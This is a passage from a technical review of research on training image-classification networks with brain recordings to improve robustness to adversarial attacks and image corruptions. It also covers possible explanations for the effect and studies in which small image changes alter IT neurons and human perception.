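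Robustness tended to rise along the sequence of areas, from V1, which already helped, to TO, which helped most. The pattern also appeared with every type of attack, with CIFAR-100 images, with three other participants, and when the researchers used the networks' features to caption photographs. Shao and colleagues conclude that the gains come from information specific to the ventral stream, because robustness depended on which area the recordings came from and the control networks did not show the same improvement.

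Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation because the pattern held under AutoAttack and the finished networks contain no noise. The researchers also tested the guided networks on adversarial images made for an ordinary network. These images fooled the guided networks less often than they fooled other conventionally trained networks, and least often when guidance came from later areas. Such transfer attacks don't use the guided network's gradients, so uninformative gradients can't explain why they succeed less often.

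The size of the gain in robustness is harder to judge because, in the original analysis, the researchers divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images. A network that falls from 80% to 40% then gets the same score as one that falls from 60% to 30%, although the first is right more often in both conditions. The ratio is suitable for comparing brain areas, but someone choosing a network for a safety-critical task would also need the accuracies.

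### Whether the later areas are better teachers

Robustness rose unevenly from area to area. V2 gave no further benefit over V1, and VO and PHC gave more robustness than LO but less than TO. These four later areas aren't arranged in a single sequence in the brain either, since LO and TO lie on the side of the visual cortex and VO and PHC lie underneath. The researchers list LO before VO and PHC in one account and after them in another, so how steadily robustness rises depends partly on the order one chooses.

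It is also odd that TO gave the best results, because it is a motion-sensitive region, often called the human MT+ complex, that object recognition studies seldom use. The researchers included it because TO and LO together cover a larger region that responds to objects, and because TO may play a part in perceiving three-dimensional shape. They also suggest another explanation for the result, that the recordings from TO were better. Its noise ceiling was higher, and the predictor trained on it was more accurate. A clearer signal could make TO the best region to train on even if LO represented objects just as robustly. One could test this by adding noise to the TO responses until they were only as reliable as those from LO or V1, and then retraining the networks.

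The controls deserve a closer look as well, because they are less severe than they sound. In the shuffled versions, the predictor received a different image from the one the network was classifying, so the target had nothing to do with the image at hand. Suppose that the wrong image *x*′ changes from one pass through the data to the next. The single output *h* that minimises the neural loss is then the same for every image:

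$$\arg\min_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{x'}\|h - g_\phi(x')\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[g_\phi(x')\big]$$

That is the average brain response, which the network can produce without using the image. The neural loss therefore barely constrains the network's features, and the control is close to ordinary training with some added disturbance. In Li and colleagues' mouse study, the shuffled matrix stayed fixed, so the network had to learn to reproduce it, and about half of the gain in adversarial robustness remained. The two studies' results may therefore differ as much because of how they shuffled the data as because one used V1 and the other used later areas.

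The fourth control used a target from a predictor with random weights, which is close to the control that the mouse study lacked. But an untrained network may respond to every image in nearly the same way, as VGG-16 did, in which case its responses would provide little information to train on.

A stronger control would be a ResNet-18 trained to name the objects in the same photographs, without any brain data. Later visual areas carry more information about object categories than V1 does, and any teacher with such information might make a student network more robust, whether it came from a brain or from labels. If the label-trained teacher did as well as TO, the result would still be interesting, but it would no longer be a reason to collect brain scans.

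Even so, the comparison between areas is the most informative part of the experiment. All seven targets came from the same person, photographs and type of predictor, so TO's advantage over V1 as a training target must come from the recordings (their content or their reliability) or from how the researchers compressed and weighted them. A smooth predictor would not explain the difference between areas, though it might produce some benefit by itself, as it may have in the mouse study.

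Neural guidance also suggests a way around the problem of missing categories, because a predictor can supply a response to any image, whereas Dapello and colleagues' fine-tuning requires recorded responses. The CIFAR-100 result is mildly encouraging, because that dataset contains many kinds of object and the researchers did not select its categories to match the scanned photographs. But the method depends on the predictor being accurate for unfamiliar objects, and it may not be, since Ren and Bashivan's V4 models did much worse on synthetic images.

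*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset for examining this problem in IT. It contains responses from seven monkeys, recorded over 109 sessions, to more than 300,000 presentations of 8,233 natural images. The dataset was used to study how prediction worsens when test images differ systematically from the training images. The same test could show how far a predictor can substitute for the brain.

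### V1, V4 and IT at the same time

Jain and colleagues tested whether matching a network to several brain areas helps more than matching it to one. They matched CORnet-Z's V1 layer to macaque V1 responses to 7,250 images, and its V4 and IT layers to responses to 3,200 images, while the network learned to classify CIFAR-100. They ran every condition ten times, using the same ten sets of starting weights for each, so that they could compare matched pairs of networks.

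Their loss adds up the matching terms for the three areas:

$$L = L_{class} + \lambda_{V1}L_{V1} + \lambda_{V4}L_{V4} + \lambda_{IT}L_{IT}$$

Besides DCCA, the researchers tried two matching losses from self-supervised learning. These losses are usually used to train a network to recognise two altered versions of a picture as the same picture. Here they match the network's activations to the monkey's neural response, after a small network reduces each to a short list of numbers.

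InfoNCE treats matching as a multiple-choice question. Given the network's list *z* for an image, it rewards the network for being closer to the neural response to that image than to the other entries in the batch:

$$L_{InfoNCE} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here *z*⁺ is the correct response, the sum runs over the correct response and the alternatives, "sim" is cosine similarity, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates the correct response from close alternatives.

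VICReg has no alternatives to reject. With *Z* and *Z*′ holding the lists for a whole batch, it combines three requirements:

$$L_{VICReg} = 2\,s(Z,Z') + 2\,[v(Z) + v(Z')] + [c(Z) + c(Z')]$$

The term *s* is the average squared distance between matching lists, so reducing it brings the network's and the monkey's versions closer together. The term *v* grows if any entry in the lists varies too little from image to image, which prevents the trivial solution of giving every image the same list. The term *c* penalises correlations between entries, so they don't all carry the same information.

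With all three areas in use, the networks trained with VICReg were significantly more accurate than the baseline on 4 of the 19 corruptions: contrast, saturation, fog and frost. The abstract reports gains on two corruptions with InfoNCE, but in the detailed results only the gain on contrast remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gains with VICReg were consistent across the ten runs. On contrast, the average gain was about 2.3 times the standard deviation of the gain across runs, though a gain this consistent could still be too small to matter in use.

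Low contrast, fog, frost and altered saturation mostly change an image's overall contrast and colour. Safarani and colleagues' V1 co-training showed nearly the opposite pattern, with no overall gain on weather effects. Training on later areas might protect against different kinds of image damage than training on V1 does, but this is only tentative because the two studies used different networks, recordings and losses.

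The shuffled comparison only partly supports the VICReg results. Networks trained on the correct pairing did significantly better than those trained on shuffled data for 9 of the 19 corruptions and on average. Jain and colleagues take this as confirmation that the gains reflect real content in the recordings. For contrast, fog and frost, the networks also beat the baseline, which supports this interpretation. On several of the others, they beat only the shuffled version, so the difference may come largely from the harm done by wrong pairings, as it seems to with DCCA.

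A plausible explanation for InfoNCE's insensitivity to shuffling is that the network can memorise which neural response to pick for each image, even a wrong one, if the pairing stays fixed throughout training. This only requires it to keep the images distinguishable, which correct recordings would also require.

It is less clear that the improvement came from using three areas. The researchers compared single areas with the combination only under DCCA, where IT alone gave significant gains on pixelated images and JPEG compression, while V1 alone, V4 alone and the combination gave none. This is weak support for the idea that IT is the better training signal. The results don't show whether VICReg with IT alone would have done as well as VICReg with all three.

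The network was also weak, classifying only about 45% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, and Pirlot and colleagues' gains from V1 data had nearly vanished in a stronger network. Each pass through the training data took 77 seconds, compared with 14 for the baseline. Jain and colleagues did not test their networks against adversarial attacks, so the study is evidence only about robustness to image corruptions.

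They give several reasons for finding less benefit than the IT fine-tuning study did. The earlier study used CORnet-S, which is much deeper than CORnet-Z and had already learned from ImageNet, so it had richer features to adjust. That study also used CKA, which is not very similar to any of their three losses. Its pictures showed single objects from a few categories and may have evoked more uniform responses, which would make a stronger and simpler target. If so, the narrow range of categories, which limited where the benefit applied, may also have helped produce it.

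### A larger set of IT recordings

Djambazovska instead used far more recordings and a simpler network. The training data came from 3,111 reliable IT sites in three macaques, with responses to 50,000 images from each animal. Recordings from two more macaques were used only for testing. The network was AlexNet with an added branch that reduced AlexNet's features to 3,000 values, then predicted each site's response with a separate output unit. The branch's loss was squared error.

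Djambazovska trained one version on the neural task alone and others on both tasks, with different weights on the neural loss. A control version received the same amount of extra classification training but no neural data. Within a few passes through the data, the versions trained on recordings got better at predicting IT, even in a monkey whose recordings were not used in training. With further training, those trained most heavily on the neural loss began to overfit. In the last monkey, whose recordings were the least reliable, the version with the most weight on the neural loss predicted IT worse than the original AlexNet.

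The version with equal weights was more accurate than the original AlexNet on some kinds of altered images. The relative improvement was 27.67% on images with elastic distortion, which bends them as if they were printed on rubber, and 12.74% on randomly rotated images. The equal-weight version did slightly worse with Gaussian noise and clearly worse with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs selected because networks get them wrong, its first guess was right no more often than the original's, but its top five guesses included the right answer more often.

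These gains are hard to attribute to the recordings, because the training and test images may overlap. The thesis says in one place that the classification images came from ImageNet's training set and in another that they came from its validation set, and it tests the networks on 10,000 validation images. It also says that training used 150,000 validation images, although ImageNet's validation set has only 50,000. An overlap would raise accuracy on both damaged and undamaged test images, and the network did improve on both. The version with extra classification training would have the same advantage, so it is the right comparison, but the published figures for image damage use the original AlexNet instead.

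The adversarial attack probably failed to find the image changes that would fool the network trained only on neural data. The attack was PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 and steps of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget is 51 brightness levels, nearly 13 times the usual 4/255. Under this attack, the network lost almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the original AlexNet fell to about 20%. Adversarially trained networks don't come close to such a result, even at much smaller budgets. Each step covered half the budget, so the search was coarse. The thesis also describes the attack as directed at the separate classifier on top of the network, so it may not have tested the network's own layers.

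A second, more informative attack targeted the whole network. The networks trained on both tasks were more accurate on attacked ImageNet images than the original AlexNet or the version with extra classification training. At attack budgets above 0.2, robustness also tended to increase with the weight on the neural loss. This is consistent with the relation Dapello and colleagues found using a different network and different recordings. However, there was no control with shuffled neural targets, so the content of the recordings may not be responsible for the improvement. Djambazovska calls the improvement "relatively small" and suggests also training the earlier layers on data from V1, V2 and V4.

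### Comparing the studies

No two of these studies used the same combination of network, neural target and test, so their results don't show which method works best. The evidence that later areas are better training targets than V1 comes from comparisons within individual studies. Neural guidance provides the clearest comparison for adversarial attacks, though the reliability of the TO recordings is the main doubt. For corruptions, the only evidence is the small advantage of IT over V1 in Jain and colleagues' DCCA networks. In the table, "comparisons" covers both control networks and tests on new animals or images.

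| Study | Brain area and species | Network | Attack or damage | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dapello and colleagues | IT, macaque | CORnet-S | PGD, ε = 1/1020 | New monkeys, two image sets, new object categories | More IT-like models were more robust and more human-like, but not on new categories |
| Shao and colleagues | Seven areas from V1 to TO, human (fMRI) | ResNet-18 | PGD at several budgets, AutoAttack, DeepFool, single-step attacks | No guidance, untrained predictor, shuffled V1 and TO | Robustness tended to rise towards later areas and was highest with TO |
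| Jain and colleagues | V1, V4 and IT together, macaque | CORnet-Z | 19 common corruptions | No neural data, shuffled recordings | Significant gains on 4 corruptions with VICReg, 1 with InfoNCE, 0 with DCCA |
| Djambazovska | IT, macaque | AlexNet | PGD, ε = 0.2 and above; blur, noise, rotation, elastic distortion | Original network, extra classification training, new monkeys | Gains on rotation, elastic distortion and PGD; losses on noise |

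## Why training on brain data changes robustness

If training on brain recordings makes a network robust by giving it a particular property, then giving it that property by other means should also make it robust. Researchers have tried this with reliance on coarse detail, generic smoothing, and the geometry of a network's responses.

### Coarse and fine detail

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. It is counted in cycles per image, where one cycle is a light stripe plus a dark stripe. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the low frequencies carry the pale shape of the dog against the darker grass, and the high frequencies carry the individual hairs and blades. Blurring the photograph removes the high frequencies, but most people would still recognise the dog.

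Photographs vary much more in their coarse structure (low spatial frequencies) than in their fine detail (high spatial frequencies). A small perturbation can therefore change the fine detail completely, but only a large one can make the coarse structure resemble another object's. A network that relies on coarse structure should be harder to fool.

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) argued in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* that this partly explains the benefit of training on V1. They retested the networks from the earlier mouse and monkey co-training studies on hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. If the low frequencies come from a ship and the high frequencies from a cat, a network's answer switches from "cat" to "ship" as the cut-off between the two ranges rises. The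 reversal frequency is the cut-off at which both answers are equally likely, expressed as a fraction of the highest frequency along the image's width. A lower reversal frequency means that the network gives more weight to low frequencies.

| Network | Average smallest successful attack (brightness steps) | Reversal frequency |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.34 | 0.528 |
| ResNet-18, trained on mouse V1 | 3.09 | 0.371 |
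| VGG-19, ordinary | 1.93 | 0.426 |
| VGG-19, trained on monkey V1 | 2.64 | 0.376 |

The attacks had to produce a particular wrong category, so their sizes cannot be compared with those in the original mouse study. Both V1-trained networks were harder to fool and relied more on coarse detail. They also improved most on noise, which mainly damages fine detail.

The difference between the species also fits the explanation. Mouse V1 neurons prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree of visual angle, and the mice's images were 67.5 degrees high, which gives 2.7 cycles per image. For the monkeys, 2.43 cycles per degree and 6.7 degrees give about 16.3 cycles per image. Training on mouse V1 should therefore shift a network further towards coarse detail, and the mouse-trained network showed both the larger shift and the larger gain in robustness. However, the two networks also differed in architecture,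 training images and training method.

The monkey result suggests that coarse detail doesn't fully explain the gain in robustness. Li and colleagues also measured the frequency below which half of an adversarial perturbation's power lies. Training on monkey V1 barely changed that frequency (from 0.316 to 0.306 cycles per pixel), although the smallest perturbation that fooled the network grew by 37%. They suspect that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that are not coarse.

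To test the explanation without brain data, they put a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the contrast of a pattern with *f* cycles per pixel by

$$H(f) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

At σ = 1.5, the blur preserves 64% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every ten pixels and 6% in stripes that repeat every four. It made the network more robust to attacks and corruptions, but too much blur lowered accuracy on corrupted images. On ImageNet, other robust networks fitted the pattern less well, so larger photographs may contain robust features at higher frequencies.

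Blurring removes much of an attack before it reaches the rest of the network. A brain-trained network receives the whole attack and must have learned to ignore it. The experiment therefore shows that discarding fine detail can protect a network, but it doesn't show that this is why brain-trained networks are robust.

### Separating a cause from a correlate

Shao and colleagues tested the frequency explanation on the networks they had guided with seven human brain areas. An attacker limited to small perturbations concentrates them at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive, so the perturbations show which frequencies the network relies on. They collected successful PGD perturbations at ε = 4/255 and measured the share of power in each frequency band. They then correlated the change in each band's share, relative to an unguided network, with the gain in robustness across seven guided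 networks and three controls.

| Cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (the "human channel") | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The human channel takes its name from a 2023 study by Subramanian and colleagues, who found that noise in this band severely disrupts people's object recognition, while noise at other frequencies has little effect.

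A correlation of 0.98 doesn't establish a cause. The shares of power add up to 100%, so a network that relies less on one band must rely more on others. Brain guidance might also change something else that raises both robustness and reliance on the human channel. If reliance on the channel itself causes robustness, increasing that reliance without brain data should make a network more robust.

The researchers did this with phase scrambling. Any image is a sum of striped patterns, each with an amplitude (its contrast) and a phase (the position of its stripes). Edges and shapes appear where the patterns line up. Phase scrambling moves the stripes to random positions, which destroys the shapes but leaves the amount of detail at every frequency unchanged. A mask *M* protects the chosen band:

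$$\phi' = \angle\big(M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)e^{i\phi_r}\big), \qquad x' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(A e^{i\phi'}\big)$$

Here *A* and φ are the original amplitudes and phases, φᵣ are random phases, ∠ takes the phase of a complex number, and 𝓕⁻¹ turns the result back into an image. The phase is original where *M* is 1 and random where *M* is 0.

Shao and colleagues replaced 30% or 50% of a ResNet-18's training images with scrambled versions. In those images only the protected band contains useful information about the object, so the network learns to rely on it. They tested the network on ordinary photographs attacked with PGD, with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 7/255.

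| Detail left intact in the altered training images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel only | Lower, and lower still with more altered images |
| Below 3.5 cycles only | About the same or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, weighted as a blur would weight them | About the same or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
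| Everything except the human channel | Lower |
| Everything except below 3.5 cycles | Lower by a larger amount |

The band with the strongest correlation therefore failed the causal test. Low frequencies did better, but the scrambled training produced only modest gains in robustness, even though it shifted networks towards low frequencies much further than brain guidance had. If reliance on low frequencies were the main cause of brain guidance's effect, the larger shift should have produced at least as large a gain.

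The mask's published settings weaken the result for the human channel. They centre the mask on 2⁴·⁵, or about 23 cycles per image, and give at least half weight only to frequencies between 16 and 32, which barely overlap the 28–56 band where the correlation appeared. The researchers confirmed that the networks came to rely more on the intended band, so the error may lie only in the published settings, but the experiment would be worth repeating with a mask that clearly covers the band.

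After scrambled training, the networks' representational geometry also differed from that of V1, V4 and TO about as much as it did after ordinary training, apart from modest gains in similarity to V1 and V4 under one low-frequency condition. Shao and colleagues suggest that scrambled training teaches a network which frequencies to use, but not which features to extract from them. They acknowledge that changing the training images may be a poor imitation of the brain, where individual neurons prefer different frequencies. Building those preferences into the architecture might work better, though filters at the front of a network can interfere with the gradients that attacks use.

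### Generic regularisation

Training on any demanding extra target, whatever it contains, might make a network's output change more smoothly. The shuffled controls are consistent with this explanation in the mouse study, where about half of the gain in adversarial robustness remained after shuffling, and are only weak evidence against it in the neural guidance study.

Smoothness alone is not much of an explanation, because for small attacks it is nearly the same thing as robustness. The largest increase in loss that an attacker can cause within an ℓ∞ budget is approximately

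$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

The right-hand side is the budget times the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss over all pixel values. A network with smaller slopes is smoother and harder to fool with small changes. A more informative test compares a brain-guided network with one that is equally smooth for another reason.

Shao, Ma and colleagues made such a comparison in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (2024). They trained five more networks with different strengths of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that also smooths the output. They tested all the networks on adversarial images made for an ordinary network. At similar levels of smoothness, the brain-guided networks classified more of these images correctly than the weight-decay networks did. When shape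 and texture conflicted, the brain-guided networks also relied more on shape.

This is good evidence that brain guidance does something weight decay doesn't, but weaker evidence that it makes a network more robust than equal smoothing would. The weight-decay networks represented images much as the ordinary network did, so attacks designed for the ordinary network would transfer to them more easily than to the brain-guided ones. Attacking each network directly and comparing networks of equal smoothness would be a fairer test.

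### How variance spreads across dimensions

Robustness also depends on how far apart a network keeps different categories. Suppose an image's features lie a distance *m* from the nearest decision boundary, and a change δ to the image moves them by at most *K* times its size. Then the classification can change only if

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{m}{K}$$

A penalty that halves all the features halves both *m* and *K*, so it does not improve robustness. A robust system needs low sensitivity and well-separated categories at the same time. Geometric explanations propose that the brain arranges its responses in a way that achieves both.

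Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues made the best-known proposal in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019). They recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 and found that the variance of the *n*th principal component fell roughly as 1/*n*. They also proved that the population's response can't be smooth if the variance falls too slowly.

A rough version of the argument treats each component as a wave across the space of possible images. If images vary along *d* dimensions, about *k*ᵈ waves have frequencies up to *k*, so the *n*th wave has a frequency of about *n*^(1/*d*). A wave's slope grows with its frequency. If the variance of the *n*th component is *n*^(−α), the average squared slope of the whole response is therefore proportional to

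$$\sum_n n^{2/d}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

This sum is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/*d*. Natural images vary along many dimensions, so the limit is just above 1. On this theory, mouse V1 represents almost as much fine detail as it can without becoming infinitely sensitive to tiny changes.

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, imposed the 1/*n* pattern on artificial networks to test whether it makes them robust. They trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the added penalty

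$$R = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n \ge 10}\left[\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)^2 + \max\left(0,\, \frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)\right]$$

Here λₙ is the variance of a layer's *n*th component, γₙ is a target proportional to 1/*n*, *N* is the number of units in the layer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term increases the penalty when the variance falls too slowly.

A network with one hidden layer became considerably more robust to PGD without training on any attacked images. In a network with three fully connected hidden layers, imposing the pattern on the last layer alone didn't help, but imposing it on all three did. In a convolutional network, imposing it on the last layer was enough. So having the pattern in the last layer does not guarantee robustness, because earlier layers may already have made the network fragile.

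The 1/*n* pattern isn't necessary for robustness either. Penalizing the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels gave better protection against attacks, and those networks did not follow 1/*n*. This fits the weak correlation between α and robustness that Kong and colleagues later found across networks. In the single-layer network, training for the pattern also spread the variance over more dimensions than ordinary training did. The smoothness theory sets only a minimum speed at which variance must fall, so it doesn't explain why slowing the fall would help.

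The biological pattern is in dispute. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) reports that a broken power law describes mouse V1 better, with later components falling off faster than earlier ones. If so, the responses have substantially fewer effective dimensions than the 2019 study suggested and are not right at the limit of smoothness. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, accept the power law but derive it from a trade-off between energy use and coding efficiency. According to their proof, a large population can encode a stimulus well even when its responses are not smooth. Their analysis is about how much information the responses contain, so a simple classifier reading them might still be easy to attack.

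### How compact and separate the categories are

Another geometric explanation concerns the manifold, the region formed by all the responses to one category. If the manifolds are small and far apart, an attacker has to move an image's features a long way to push them into another category. This is closer to DiCarlo and colleagues' picture of crumpled sheets that flatten out along the ventral stream.

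In a 2025 talk to the Vision Sciences Society, Shao, Zhou and Beck reported that category manifolds in the human brain become smaller, lower-dimensional and easier to separate along the ventral stream. Networks guided by those areas acquired these properties, and the properties predicted how much robustness each network gained. Noise in the scans could explain part of the pattern, because noise spreads out the responses within each category and the recordings from TO were unusually reliable.

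In *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) then went beyond correlation with a method called manifold guidance, which trains a network to match the geometry of the brain's categories without having to match the response to each image. They report that this was enough to reproduce the tendency for later areas to give more robustness, though only qualitatively.

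This test comes closer than any other causal test so far to reproducing the effect of neural guidance, so it favours category geometry over spatial frequency as the main explanation in that setting. But the target still came from brain scans and contained information about categories. A target from an artificial network might work just as well if its categories were equally compact and well separated.

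### An experiment that could decide

The explanation may differ between brain areas. Reliance on coarse detail fits the mouse V1 results best, though generic regularisation probably contributes too. Category geometry is the better candidate for later human visual areas. Testing these explanations against each other would require training one architecture on several targets, each preserving only some properties of the brain's responses.

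| Training target | What equal robustness would suggest |
|---|---|
| Outputs of a small network with no brain training, matched to the brain predictor in smoothness and spread of variance | Generic regularisation or the variance pattern is enough |
| Brain responses with whole categories exchanged, so that every dog is paired with a response to a car | Compact, separate categories matter, but not which categories the brain treats as similar |
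| Outputs of a network trained on category labels, with equally compact and separate categories | The geometry matters, but it need not come from a brain |

Each comparison would also need a network trained on the intact brain responses and one trained with no extra target. Each image would have to keep the same target throughout training, because otherwise the network could do well by predicting an average response. The researchers would need to use equally reliable targets and attack each trained network directly, including with gradient-free attacks. If the network trained on the intact responses were still the most robust, that would be strong evidence that the recordings contain something useful beyond smoothness and category structure.

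## Whether brain-like or robust models make the same errors as people

Training on brain data may make a network fail less often under attack, but a supervisor can predict the remaining errors only if the same images are hard for both the network and people. The brain's reliability also matters, because a network that copied visual cortex perfectly would copy its weaknesses too.

### Small image changes can alter IT neurons

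Neurons in IT turn out to be easier to disturb than most researchers expected. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, looked for the small image changes that most affected 21 recording sites in the IT cortex of one macaque. They defined the sensitivity of site *i* as

$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|\Big]$$

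Here *r*ᵢ(*x*) is the site's response to photograph *x*, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its responses across ordinary photographs. Dividing by σᵢ puts neurons and network units on the same scale. The budget ε is an ℓ2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of ε = 1 spread evenly over a standard 224 × 224 colour image shifts each value by about two-thirds of a brightness step.

PGD needs gradients, which nobody can compute for a monkey's neurons, so the researchers attacked a stand-in, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fitted to the 21 sites. Each day they took new photographs and used PGD to find the changes that the stand-in predicted would raise or lower a site's response most. They then showed the monkey the original and altered images and retrained the stand-in on the responses. By the sixth day, changes with ε = 1 altered the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much as on the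 second day.

In an ordinary ResNet-50, attacks changed the units just before the classifier by more than ten times their normal variation. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. This last difference may be larger than measured, because the researchers could attack the networks directly but the neurons only through an imperfect stand-in.

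The attacks could reverse a site's preferences. Changes with an average ε of about 4 made an image from one of a site's least preferred categories drive it as strongly as images from its favourite category. At ε = 10, such images produced an average of 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the favourite categories. People could hardly see the smallest changes. When they judged whether two images shown in quick succession were identical, their accuracy at ε = 1 was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

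### Why perception can stay stable

Guo and colleagues call it an "apparent paradox" that perception seems robust when the neurons behind it are sensitive. They suggest that either primate object recognition is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects the neurons' errors, in the IT population as a whole or in a later area.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is a paradox only if a few IT neurons determine which category a monkey sees. If the category depends on a large population, an attack on one neuron need not change it. They add that a system can be robust even if its individual neurons are not, and vice versa. This seems right, but they assume that the altered images did not fool the monkey. The monkey only had to keep its gaze steady, so nobody knows what it would have recognised.

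A rough calculation shows how a population could help. Suppose a small change δ alters neuron *i* by *g*ᵢ · δ, where *g*ᵢ is the neuron's gradient. The largest change to one neuron is ε‖*g*ᵢ‖. If a later area averages *N* neurons whose gradients all have length *G* and point in unrelated directions, the largest change to the average is

$$\epsilon\,\Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\Big\| = \frac{\epsilon G}{\sqrt{N}}$$

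Averaging over 100 neurons cuts the attack's effect to a tenth. If all of them respond more to dogs than to cats, averaging preserves that difference. The protection is weaker when the neurons' gradients overlap. Artificial networks can average too, so averaging can't be the whole explanation for human robustness.

If the protection comes from how later areas read IT, a network trained to match IT responses would not acquire it. This is a reason to expect less protection from training on IT recordings than the stability of human vision suggests, although the evidence comes from one monkey.

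### Images that change people's answers

Guo and colleagues' other suggestion, that perception is less robust than it seems, is easier to test in people. For *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo recruited 119 people online to sort pictures into nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds. They had altered many of the pictures using PGD on either an ordinary ResNet-50 or one of three adversarially trained versions.

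Changes computed from the ordinary network had little effect on people at any budget up to ε = 30. With changes computed from a network trained at ε = 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category at a budget of ε = 30. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph from the target category within the same budget did not work.

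A budget of 30 is large, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20 brightness steps. Guo and colleagues point out that a budget above 20 is enough to fool people by pasting in an object from another category. The people in this experiment may therefore have been correctly reporting an animal that the algorithm had added to the picture. But the same budget did not produce recognisable animals with the ordinary network, so the robust network evidently relies on features that mean more to people.

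This is partly reassuring for a supervisor, because an image that fools the robust network at a high perturbation budget will often look wrong to a person as well. But the change had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as it disrupted a second robust network, so attacks between those two sizes fool the network and leave people unaffected.

### Controlling neurons with images

Researchers can also use robust networks to steer neural activity. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, ran six experiments with three monkeys. In each, they typically recorded about ten IT sites while the animal viewed more than 10,000 photographs, then fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the responses overnight. They used the network to alter new photographs, aiming to raise the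 activity of chosen sites without changing that of the others.

One site fired 54 to 294 spikes a second in response to the original photographs and averaged 514 in response to the altered versions. In four experiments that targeted combinations of sites, the average intended change was 2.7 standard deviations of normal activity, about two and a half times the unintended change. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals. The researchers suggest that many states of IT may correspond to one percept, but they didn't test what the monkeys perceived. Their suggestion fits Lonnqvist and colleagues' argument.

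The network predicted stronger and more precise effects than the neurons showed, but this doesn't necessarily mean it processes images differently from the monkey. When the researchers replaced the monkey's neurons with units from the network itself, imperfect fitting alone made the effects about five times less precise than predicted.

Robust networks control IT neurons better than standard networks that predict them equally well. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 at five sites in face-selective parts of IT in each of two macaques. They used each network to turn each of ten photographs into a series of 11 images meant to raise or lower a site's activity step by step. The correlation between intended and actual activity was 0.86 with the robust network and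 0.47 with the standard one in the first monkey, and 0.71 and 0.31 in the second. The robust network changed the outlines of faces, while the standard one changed textures such as hair and fur.

Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports the same pattern with ten networks and five macaques, including sites in V3 and V4. Most of the networks predicted responses to natural photographs similarly well, but adversarially trained networks of two architectures consistently gave good control.

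A regression can predict a neuron's responses well but be a poor guide to controlling them. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that prediction only requires the right weights for features that vary a lot among natural photographs. Controlling a neuron requires changing the image in the direction of the weights, so errors in the other weights matter too.

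Suppose a neuron responds only to one feature, which has variance 1, and the fitted weights are 1 for that feature and 3 for a second feature with variance 0.01. On natural photographs, the prediction still correlates with the neuron at

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3^2 \times 0.01}} \approx 0.96$$

But a step of length 1 along the fitted weights mostly changes the second feature, which doesn't affect the neuron. The regression predicts a change of √10, or about 3.2, but the neuron's response changes by only 0.32. Wang and colleagues note that the features that vary little in real images are mostly fine detail, and that networks that fail at control tend to alter fine detail. Some of these networks can still predict which images made by other networks will drive a neuron, which would make sense if their errors lie in directions that the better images avoid.

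A network can depend on details that barely vary in ordinary photographs. Neither a neuroscientist nor a supervisor will discover this dependence by testing the network on more ordinary photographs.

### Model metamers

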